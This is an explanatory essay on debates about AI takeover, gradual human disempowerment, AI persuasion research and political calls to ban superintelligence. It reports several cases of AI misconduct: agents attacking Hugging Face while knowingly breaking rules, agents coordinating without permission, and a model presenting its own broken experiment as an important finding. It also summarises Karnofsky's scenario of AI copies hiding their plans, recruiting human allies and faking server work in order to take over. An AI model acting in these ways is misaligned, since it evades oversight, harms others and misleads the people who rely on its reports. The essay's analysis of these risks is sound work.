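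The baby cannot pay or dismiss its mother as a boss could, but it gets its way because evolution has made her care about it. Hinton concludes that developers should train AI to have "maternal instincts" instead of trying to keep it submissive, because systems much smarter than us will find ways around any control. In a talk in Toronto, he urged technology leaders to stop thinking of AI as an executive assistant, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. He expects that most such systems would choose to keep their maternal instinct, because a mother does not want her child to die. Bostrom's point that agents tend to protect their present aims applies here too, but in this case the tendency works in people's favour.

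Entrepreneur reports that Hinton admits he does not know how to build such an instinct. The baby in his example also has very little power, if power means deciding what happens even when others object. Its crying can get its mother out of bed, but it cannot refuse a vaccination. It is safe because its mother loves it, and she makes the decisions. Babies also grow up, whereas people looked after by a superintelligence might stay dependent on it for good. Hinton's proposal is therefore a way to avoid extinction if humans have already lost control, but it would not keep them in charge.

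### Designing obedience

LeCun answered that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of LeCun's own idea, which is to hardwire AI systems so that they can act only to complete the objectives people give them, within certain guardrails. The two most important guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy, with many simpler ones below them, such as not running people over (midian182, *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"*). The system would also need to predict the results of its actions. At Brown University in April 2026, LeCun said that acting without this ability is "a very bad way to produce an action" and might be dangerous (Brown University, 2026).

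This is a different argument from the one about staff, because an economist who works for a minister hasn't been hardwired to submit. If LeCun's machines obeyed, it would be because of how engineers had built them, and the example of human bosses is very little evidence about whether engineers can build machines that obey.

A system built this way predicts the result of each plan and rejects any that breaks a guardrail, so it should be more dependable than one that has merely picked up good habits in training. But someone has to express "submission to humans" in a form that a machine can compute, including which humans it should obey when they disagree. Submission and empathy can also conflict, as when a caring parent refuses to let a toddler play in the road. The guardrails also depend on accurate predictions. If the system does not foresee that its catalyst will use up the oxygen, or does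 not recognise this as harm, it will go ahead.

LeCun has said that harmful actions are "easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective", as Carlier and Davidson quote him. In an exchange reproduced in *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, he wrote that AI systems would have to be specifically designed to take over, "Whereas we will obviously design them to not do so." A reader replied that this ignores the possibility of failing to build what one intended. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though OpenAI had not designed them to. LeCun blames the barriers for the attack, and told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right, the companies expected to make superintelligent AI obedient already have trouble with the much older problem of containing a program.

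He could reply that engineers usually learn from their failures. Cars became safer over many decades because people survived to study the crashes. The same approach could work for AI if each failure is small enough to recover from and the system does not hide it. So far, nobody has shown how to guarantee that a system much more intelligent than its makers will obey them, or proved that it is impossible.

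## How AI could gain power through numbers, firms and delegated authority

Several versions of the threat from AI do not depend on a single brilliant machine taking control. A brilliant person rarely ends up running a country, and perhaps a brilliant machine would not either, but humans came to dominate other animals collectively. In some versions, the machines are no cleverer than people. They gain power because there are so many of them, or because people find it profitable to let them make decisions.

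### Hundreds of millions of copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimates how many AI systems there might be. He imagines a system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, but no more. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it, just as developing Windows cost Microsoft far more than running a copy costs a user. So a company that could afford to create one such system could afford to run a great many.

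Karnofsky assumes that training an AI takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running each copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10³⁰/10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for a year. That many copies would be more than 1,000 times Google's workforce and about 6% of the world's working-age population. If they worked at human speed around the clock, each would work more than four times the hours of a full-time employee, so together they would do the work of over a billion people.

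The number of copies depends only on the ratio of the two assumptions. Karnofsky took both from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computation human-level AI might need, and he chose values that fit its arrival around 2036. If each copy needed ten times as much computation and training needed the same amount, there would be 30 million copies. But Karnofsky notes that the report's central estimates would give more copies than his, because they also increase the computation needed for training.

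The calculation estimates the number of workers but gives little indication of what they would achieve. Copies of one model share its blind spots, and nobody has experience finding useful work for 300 million new employees in a year. Many jobs also need laboratories, vehicles or hands. Karnofsky expects the copies to overcome some of these limits by earning money, renting more computers and finding ways to run more copies on the same chips.

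Karnofsky assumes that the AI systems want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate to do it, and asks whether they could succeed. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who can reach us only through the internet. If people tried to stop the systems by switching off their servers, he argues, the systems could persuade or pay human allies to rent property and computers for them, or could make it look as if a company's servers were still doing the company's work. Until they were ready, they would mostly behave well, like rebels who avoid hopeless attacks on the government. Having many companies with rival AIs would not help if the AIs sided with each other.

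This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks that a program without a body could never be dangerous. But it assumes that an enormous conspiracy could stay hidden while recruiting people, any of whom might talk. OpenAI's July agents showed that AI systems can already work together in large numbers without permission. But there were only about 1,200 of them, while Karnofsky's calculation has about 250,000 times as many, and they left enough records for investigators to reconstruct much of what they had done.

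### Firms that run themselves

Patel forecasts that automated firms will win "in normal capitalist ways", which would require no conspiracy. A company whose managers and staff are AI systems could work all night, copy its best employee and share what one department learns with all the others. It could win customers by being cheaper and faster, even if none of its AI systems were a genius.

Competition can change who runs an industry without open conflict. Suppose automated firms start with 1% of a market and grow by 30% a year, while their competitors grow by 3%. After ten years the automated firms still have less than a tenth of the market and are easy to dismiss, but after 20 years they have about half.

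The same competitive pressure applies to human supervision. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that companies with strict human oversight will fall behind companies that let AI decide on investments, suppliers and prices. A manager who reads every decision before approving it becomes the slowest part of the business. A board may understand the danger of reducing these checks and still do so because a competitor already has.

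Automated firms would not by themselves take power away from humans, because their human shareholders would collect the profits and could replace the managers, whether human or AI. Patel's scenario could therefore leave a few very rich people in charge. Kulveit and colleagues think this is a real danger, but they also think power could pass to the AI systems themselves, and most of their argument is about how that might happen.

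### Gradual disempowerment

The argument has six steps:

1. The economy, governments and culture broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on their side partly by deliberate choices, such as how to vote and what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot work without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence will weaken.
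4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. For example, companies can use wealth to influence laws, and then use the laws to become wealthier.
6. If all the systems drift away from human interests together, people may lose the ability to command resources or influence what happens, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

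The argument depends mostly on its second step. Kulveit and colleagues use the example of a cup of coffee, which farmers, shippers and baristas supply because customers can pay. Most customers can pay because somebody needs their work. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of it. If AI did nearly all the work, wages would no longer give most people influence over what the economy produces. They could still live on investments or state benefits, but they would depend on whoever decides whether to keep paying them.

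Governments also need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. In Moscow in August 1991, an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. A government with an automated army and police would not have to worry about such refusals. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they do not depend on taxing them. This is some of the best evidence for the argument because it comes from real countries, but there are exceptions such as Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil in the North Sea and has remained one.

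Their argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems also write, recommend and repeat ideas, a harmful one might keep spreading even if it destroyed the people who believed it. Their early example, which did little harm, is "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's chatbot in 2023. Users posted its conversations online, the posts became training data, and other companies' models could later imitate it with little prompting.

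Kulveit and colleagues argue that using healthy institutions to correct unhealthy ones can move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, for instance, people come to depend on the state for their living just as the state stops depending on them for revenue. This is a good reason to design such payments carefully, but it does little to show that they would fail. Pensioners depend on the state for much of their income, and they are among the voters whom politicians are most reluctant to upset.

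The argument changes the conflict premise by placing the conflict between what institutions reward and what people need. No AI system has to want anything that its owner objects to, and each could do exactly what it was told. The argument also partly answers Katja Grace's objection that the usual argument for AI risk would apply equally to corporations. Until now, corporations have needed people as workers and customers, which has limited how far they could go against human interests.

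*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, notes that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while humans gradually lose influence. That is far from certain. People who lost their jobs could still vote for some time, and they might vote to tax, slow or ban the systems that replaced them. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to resist such measures. The outcome could depend on whether voters react while governments still need them, and gradual change makes it harder to know when to react.

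### Changing people's minds

An AI that could persuade people would need less force and money to gain power. Researchers have tested AI persuasion on political opinions, which are easy to measure before and after a conversation.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants discussed an issue with a model that was trying to change their minds, and the researchers compared their opinions with those of people who had no such conversation. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. These gains are relative, so if a conversation would otherwise move people by 8 points on a 100-point scale, a 51% gain would move them by about 12. The most persuasive combination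 of methods moved people by about 16 points on average, and in one experiment more than a third of the initial effect remained a month later.

Making the models larger or tailoring their arguments to each person made less difference. The models mostly persuaded people by giving them a lot of information. But when Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims, they found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

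In another 2025 study, Francesco Salvi and colleagues found that tailoring had a larger effect. They had 900 Americans debate either a human or OpenAI's GPT-4 online. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants agreed with it more after the debate were 81% higher than with a human opponent who had no such facts. In pairings where one was more persuasive than the other, GPT-4 with these facts was the more persuasive about 64% of the time. Without them, it had no clear advantage over humans. The study tested only one model in short, structured debates, so the much larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues is better evidence of how much tailoring usually adds.

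These effects seem less alarming when compared with those of ordinary campaigning. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 30- to 60-second campaign videos. Across three policies, liberal and conservative, the chatbot was no more persuasive than the videos. Like a chatbot that can hold millions of conversations at once, a video can reach millions of people, and it takes less of their time.

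The experiments also cannot show how many people would choose to argue politics with a machine, because the researchers recruited the participants and gave them the task. Outside a survey, people can close the chat, and an opposing campaign can use a chatbot too. Still, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the research, describes experiments in three countries in which short AI dialogues shifted voters' preferences, and some of the effect lasted more than a month.

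More importantly, people lose nothing by changing an answer in a survey. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this criticism in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) and predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. They say that even a test in which models tried to get participants to give up a £20 bonus was easy, because the money went to charity and people often give to charity anyway. An AI trying to get a technician to hand over passwords would be asking for much more. None of the experiments above tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, so the results on political persuasion are evidence that AI could influence elections, but much weaker evidence that it could recruit accomplices.

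### Slow institutions and uncooperative people

Narayanan and Kapoor think arguments about superintelligence confuse capability with power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI will keep becoming more capable, perhaps without limit. But they expect people to decide how much power it gets, and to decide slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, for the same reasons that electricity and self-driving cars were slow to arrive. Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors and generators did little for productivity, because factories saw large gains only after owners had redesigned the buildings and retrained the workers. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because a car that learns from its mistakes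 on a public road can kill someone. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, because its mistakes are harmless.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect markets to punish recklessness. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise took more risks and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they admit that social media went differently. Competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely more on recommendation algorithms in their feeds, and regulators were slow to act, partly because it is hard to prove which harms a feed has caused. The harms of gradual disempowerment would be much more like those of social media than those of a car crash. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although an army that fears falling behind a rival has one of the strongest reasons to let machines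 make decisions.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position with more emphasis on how much has to change. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they still expect organisations to set the pace of change. Even if AI designs new drugs quickly, for example, clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues regard such bottlenecks as something to study and often to remove, since testing drugs faster would save lives. The bottlenecks are a less dependable protection than they might seem, because people created many of them for other reasons and have good motives for removing them.

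People could also obstruct an AI's plans. Adam Elkus argues in The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (2023) that in stories of an AI takeover, the machine's plans go more smoothly than any human planner's ever have. Vladimir Putin controlled a large army and intelligence service when he invaded Ukraine in 2022, but his subordinates told him what he wanted to hear, and he badly misjudged how hard Ukrainians would fight. American health authorities had enormous resources but could not get much of the public to wear masks. Uber and Lyft drivers worked together to trick the companies' software into raising fares. Elkus says people who worry that machines will misunderstand human instructions should also consider how thoroughly humans would frustrate a machine that tried to instruct them.

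Elkus admits that none of this decisively refutes the takeover scenarios. His examples are strongest against a plan in which an AI must deceive many people in the right order, with no chance to try again. They are weaker against Karnofsky's scenario of a large AI population, which could make thousands of separate attempts and needs only some of them to succeed. Putin has also stayed in power despite his mistakes, which have harmed Ukrainians as well as Russians.

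### When people hand over authority willingly

Practical obstacles to AI control protect people only while they resist it. A business owner who wants an AI to run the warehouse will give it the passwords, teach it the exceptions and tell the staff to follow its instructions. Even the drivers who tricked Uber's software had already agreed to let it assign their work and set their fares.

Narayanan himself may expect much of this. According to *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he has described a future in which chief executives could leave most or all of a company's big decisions to AI systems. In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also write that requiring a human to approve every AI decision usually fails, because either the person approves decisions without scrutiny or the system "is outcompeted by a less safe solution". The second outcome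 is close to what Kulveit and colleagues describe in their argument about competition.

They disagree about what happens next. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control in other ways, such as auditing AI systems, limiting what each can access, making its actions reversible, and stopping it automatically when it crosses a threshold. They predict that more and more human jobs will consist of such supervision. They also think an AI would have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones, and that a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly would be shut down if it stole them. OpenAI's July agents did misbehave in a test, as this view would predict, but the test damaged another company.

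People can in principle take back authority they have delegated, just as a board can dismiss a chief executive. That becomes harder if nobody left in the company knows how to do the job. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace, even before it can replace them. Young accountants who expect AI to do the accounts may train for something else, and ten years later their company may have no one to check the AI's work or take over if it fails.

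For now, companies have practical reasons not to delegate too much to AI. No model passed Hong's November test on Epoch AI's own work, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top scorers on Epoch's index of AI benchmarks. Those two roughly tied on the index but were 17 points apart on Hong's test. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, a serious weakness in a system that might have to choose between them.

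In the October round of the same test, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. An experienced researcher would probably have noticed the mistake, but a manager who read only the conclusion might not. Hong and colleagues point out that a score of 65% does not mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the remaining items may be the hardest, and someone still has to find and fix every error.

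Freelance work shows a similar gap, though it is closing. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on an index of real projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best model when the index began.

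People readily hand over tasks that a model does well enough. In Epoch's November test, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Epoch had already dropped making basic charts from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate chart-making in their daily work.

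## Who has warned the public, and how opponents describe the warning

How much authority people give AI depends partly on whether they think it could be dangerous. For decades after Turing's broadcast, the public heard about the danger mainly from novelists and film-makers. That began to change in 2014, and by December 2026 a US senator was calling AI a national emergency on the Senate floor.

### From a philosopher's book to a one-sentence statement

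Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a New York Times best seller and, according to Undark, gave authority to an idea that many people had regarded as science fiction. Celebrities then brought the warning to far more people than a philosopher could. Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December 2014 that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Elon Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon, and Bill Gates wrote that he did not understand why some people were unconcerned. None of them was an AI researcher, and they mostly offered conclusions or analogies, such as Hawking's flooded anthill, rather than arguments a listener could check step by step.

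Critics at the time mostly answered that superintelligence was too far off to worry about. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, wrote that many researchers placed it "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The roboticist Rodney Brooks compared the fear to seeing a more efficient car engine and expecting warp drives. This argument was reasonable when an AI system could do only one thing well, such as play *Jeopardy!*, but it is much weaker now.

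By 2023 many of the people giving the warning were building the technology. In May of that year the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement. Its signatories wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but LeCun did not. The statement doesn't propose a policy or explain why AI might kill everyone. That is presumably why people with very different views could sign it, but it also meant that readers could judge the warning only by who had signed it.

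### A book and a call for prohibition

Eliezer Yudkowsky has written about the danger since the early 2000s. In September 2025, he and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a book making their case, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow an AI through training instead of designing it, and so cannot choose what goals it ends up with. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar contains energy, but people went on to invent sweeteners that contain none. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have similarly unintended goals, and to kill everyone in pursuing them. They want a treaty to stop its development everywhere.

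The book's title is worded as a certainty, and Grace doubts that arguments of this kind can justify that. But readers who disagree with the book can at least say which step in its argument seems wrong.

A month later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, organised a call to prohibit superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* describes the unusual mix of signatories. (The institute donates to Transformer's publisher.) They included five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry and Meghan, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser. Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, also signed, as did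 Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early supporter of Donald Trump.

Most of these people have no special knowledge of machine learning, so their signatures show how far the worry had spread, not whether it is correct. The condition about public buy-in was a larger change from 2023, when the experts had asked for AI risk to be made a priority. This call would give ordinary people a veto. It did not sway the White House, whose AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" the week before.

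### A resignation at Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of racing to superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

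Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, but not fake. He said that researchers see the hazards clearly and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not make that decision alone.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment means making an AI's aims match what people want), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". According to Common Dreams, he added that the risk from present models is low. Alex Turner, who proved the theorem about power and keeping options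 open and had left Google DeepMind in June, also agreed with Coxon. Jonathan Richard Schwarz, another former DeepMind researcher, was worried instead about the power that AI companies were concentrating, and said he had turned down offers from others for that reason.

Hubinger's figure of 10% over a decade is about 1% a year if spread evenly. There are no past cases to check it against. It is one expert's judgement, and people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to choose a career in alignment. Still, Hubinger knows more than almost anyone about what Anthropic can do to control its models. His remark about the missing plan is easier to assess than his probability, because Anthropic could refute it by publishing a plan.

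### The bill in Congress

Five days before Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes messages that OpenAI's agents sent each other in July, including "We should obey collective". It also lists past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their safeguards fell behind. Casar said the most advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck".

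The two men unveiled the bill on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. The bill would also have the United States seek agreements to ban superintelligence abroad.

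What the bill would ban depends on how it defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, any AI that someone could easily modify to do so, and any AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching humans is a much lower bar than far exceeding the best of them. Mollick estimates that Claude Fable 5.2 almost meets the lower bar already, so a strict regulator might ban its successor, while a lenient one might find nothing to ban for years. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to deceive humans or to help design biological weapons.

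Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach" than the bill's.

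Trump had told the United Nations that week that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said. He seems to accept that superintelligence would bring enormous power. Unlike Sanders, he assumes that the country that builds it will keep that power. People who fear losing control of AI reject that assumption.

By December, the bill had not advanced since reaching the Senate Commerce Committee in September, according to Gioino (2026) in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. Sanders declared an emergency on 2 December, but this changed no law because only the president can formally declare one. He plans to reintroduce the bill in January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers. That improves its chances of a hearing more than its chances of becoming law. Sanders expects to chair the committee on health, education, labor and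 pensions, not the Commerce Committee, and Trump could veto the bill if Congress passed it.

The bill may matter more as a campaign document. A September poll found that a majority of likely voters support it. In *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, Wu (2026) quotes Sanders as saying that "candidates have got to start talking about it now". In *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, Curi (2026) expects him to make human survival a theme of the 2028 presidential race. Abdul El-Sayed, the newly elected senator from Michigan, has backed similar proposals. Sanders expects opponents to criticize him, and told the Senate, "I would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

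### The charge of science fiction

LeCun calls an AI takeover science fiction. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on AI's social and economic impact at Stanford, develops the point in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a July 2026 essay in Persuasion. He writes that everyone knows the scenario because films constantly show robots running amok. His point is fair, because people tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily picture it, and many people could picture a robot uprising long before anyone gave them a reason to expect one.

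But where an idea comes from does not settle whether it is true. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, which the physicist Leo Szilard read before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Wells also described a time machine, and only physics could show which of the two to worry about. A listener who dismisses the argument about AI because "it is science fiction" has judged only where the argument came from.

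Kaplan also addresses the argument itself, saying that self-improvement always runs into a limit. He gives the example of a browser that takes ten seconds to fetch a page, then one second, then a tenth, but can never fetch the page before the user asks for it. That is true, but the browser still became 100 times faster, and Kaplan gives no reason to think that the limit for AI is near human ability.

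He also says that computers have no goals beyond their instructions, and that a program that does something else has a "bug". Calling the failure a bug shifts the blame for it but doesn't reduce the damage. Kaplan wrote the day after news of the Hugging Face attack broke, and was reassured that the AI had finished its task and "dutifully reported its results". But investigators later found that many of the agents had known they were breaking the rules.

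### Who gains from the warning

James O'Sullivan of University College Cork argued in Noema in December 2025 that talk of superintelligence serves people who already hold power. Such talk could help AI companies in three ways. Executives who warn that their product could end the world are also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned. A company that helps to write the safety rules can favour rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Politicians who focus on a future superintelligence also have less time to deal with what the same companies are doing to workers or to privacy.

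With this description, O'Sullivan asks listeners to judge the speaker. That is irrelevant when the speaker has given an argument. The argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book would be just as good or bad if a rival of the chip industry were secretly paying them. But judging the speaker is reasonable with the 2023 statement or Hubinger's 10%, where the speakers ask people to trust their judgement.

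A speaker's motives can greatly affect how much a warning should change a listener's mind. Suppose an executive would issue a warning with a probability of 80% if the danger were serious and 40% if it were not, because the publicity is useful either way. The warning should then double the listener's odds that the danger is serious, raising a 10% probability to about 18%. Now suppose an employee who must give up a career to speak out would do so with a probability of 20% if the danger were serious and 2% if it were not. That warning should multiply the odds by ten, raising the same 10% to about 53%.

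These numbers are invented, and the second calculation works only for an employee chosen in advance. AI companies employ thousands of people, so one or two would probably resign in alarm even if the danger were slight. Coxon's resignation is therefore weaker evidence of danger than the 53% figure implies, but stronger evidence than an advertisement would be. He denied that his fears were a "marketing stunt", and it seems unlikely that Anthropic's head of alignment science admitted the company has no plan in order to attract investors.

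O'Sullivan's account also fits some of the people giving the warning much better than others. Hawking had no AI company, and Sanders wants to dissolve companies that break his ban. Trump, the most powerful politician in the dispute, is on the other side. Yet Sanders relies on the authority of people in the industry, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, who are both still building the systems they warn about. If their motives make them unreliable, Sanders loses some of his best-known support.

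In 2016 Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, raised a different doubt about the people giving the warning, who could easily overlook harms that rarely affected them. She wrote in the New York Times that for the affluent white men who dominated the debate, the biggest risk might be "the rise of an artificially intelligent apex predator", but that people who already face bias were under threat now. Her evidence was that software used to predict which defendants would reoffend was twice as likely to wrongly flag black people as white people, and that Google showed women fewer advertisements for highly paid jobs than it showed men.

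Whether a danger is real does not depend on who notices it, however, and an AI that killed everybody would also kill people who were already badly treated. The people giving the warning have also become more varied since 2016, although most of the best-known researchers among them are still men. Crawford is more convincing when she argues that present harms deserve more attention, which could be true even if a takeover is possible. Researchers have since tested whether the warning takes attention away from those harms. In 2017 Robert Hart, writing in Undark, found no evidence that it did, and suspected the opposite. He pointed to a new Cambridge centre for studying AI, whose $13 million in funding came largely through the work of an institute known for studying extinction.

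### Dangers that AI could reduce

Kaplan objects mainly to the argument, not to anyone's motives. He asks readers to replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and notice how much more plausible the claim becomes. AI might help design a universal vaccine, deflect an asteroid or prevent famine when supply chains collapse. More than a million people die on the roads each year, and he thinks self-driving vehicles could cut the toll by 80 to 90%. He argues that people will be too cautious if they count the dangers AI adds but not those it removes.

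But most of these benefits do not seem to require superintelligence. Kaplan himself calls the AI now transforming research at Stanford "merely the current early wave". A ban on superintelligence alone would still allow self-driving cars, although the pause in Sanders's bill could delay other useful systems.

Delaying superintelligence would also delay the benefits that do require it. Suppose that all other threats together carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and that a safe superintelligence would remove them entirely. Waiting ten years then adds about one percentage point to the chance of extinction. The wait is worthwhile if the extra time lowers the chance that superintelligence itself causes extinction by more than a point, say from 10% to 8%. If the extra time would do nothing for safety, Kaplan is right and the delay only adds risk. This calculation leaves out the people who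 would die in those ten years of diseases that a superintelligence could have cured.

Kaplan's argument about enforcement is stronger. Andrea Miotti had proposed an international treaty against superintelligence, and Kaplan objected that no test separates a superintelligent system from an ordinary one. Satellite images also can't show whether a data centre is training a model or streaming films. Sanders and Casar have since offered a definition of superintelligence, but someone would still have to measure whether a system meets it.

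### Messages chosen by testing

Andrew Ng once compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter to his newsletter's readers, he writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He now objects to organisations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". He cites a large British study in which warnings of extinction mostly failed, while messages about AI in warfare and damage to the environment did better.

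Ng worries that a campaign built this way ends up with the most frightening message rather than the most accurate one. As an example, he blames oil companies for years of fear-mongering about nuclear power, which he says led to millions of early deaths from air pollution. When someone argues against AI, Ng considers the merits of the argument, but also whether the person's position is consistent or they promote "whatever concerns they think will sway the public at a given moment".

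That is a sensible check on a campaigner, but testing a message does not make it false. Health authorities test vaccination leaflets, and companies test advertisements. The test results also suggest that Ng's description does not fit the extinction warning very well, because campaigners who cared only about what persuades people would have dropped extinction and talked about water use and children. Yudkowsky has made the same unpopular claim for two decades. Anyone who judges speakers by their interests would also have to consider Ng's, since he has founded several AI businesses.

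Sanders's motives are harder to judge. His December speech covered jobs, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being as well as human survival. A politician might give that speech because he believed it or because its themes polled well. His motive would become clear only if talking about extinction began to lose him votes.

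## What the public believes about machine intelligence and its danger

Many Americans now think some machines are already smarter than a person, a possibility that people who warned about superintelligence once had to persuade the public to accept. In July 2026 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,110 adults whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person. 33% said better, 29% said worse, and 25% said about the same.

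### Cleverer than the president

YouGov also asked how AI compares with 13 well-known people. Among Americans, 52% said that AI thinks better than Donald Trump and 19% said that it thinks worse. The result for Joe Biden was similar (51% to 17%), and the gap was narrower for Barack Obama (37% to 27%). Only the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was rated above AI, with 27% saying that AI thinks worse than he does and 23% that it thinks better. More people also rated AI's thinking above their own than below it.

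About half of Americans think AI is a better thinker than their president. Someone who agrees with Patel could conclude that thinking well does not bring power, since the president is still in charge. But people who fear superintelligence could find it alarming that so many already consider AI cleverer than the person who would have to control it. YouGov did not ask whether AI's ability to think makes it dangerous, so the poll does not show whether people draw either conclusion.

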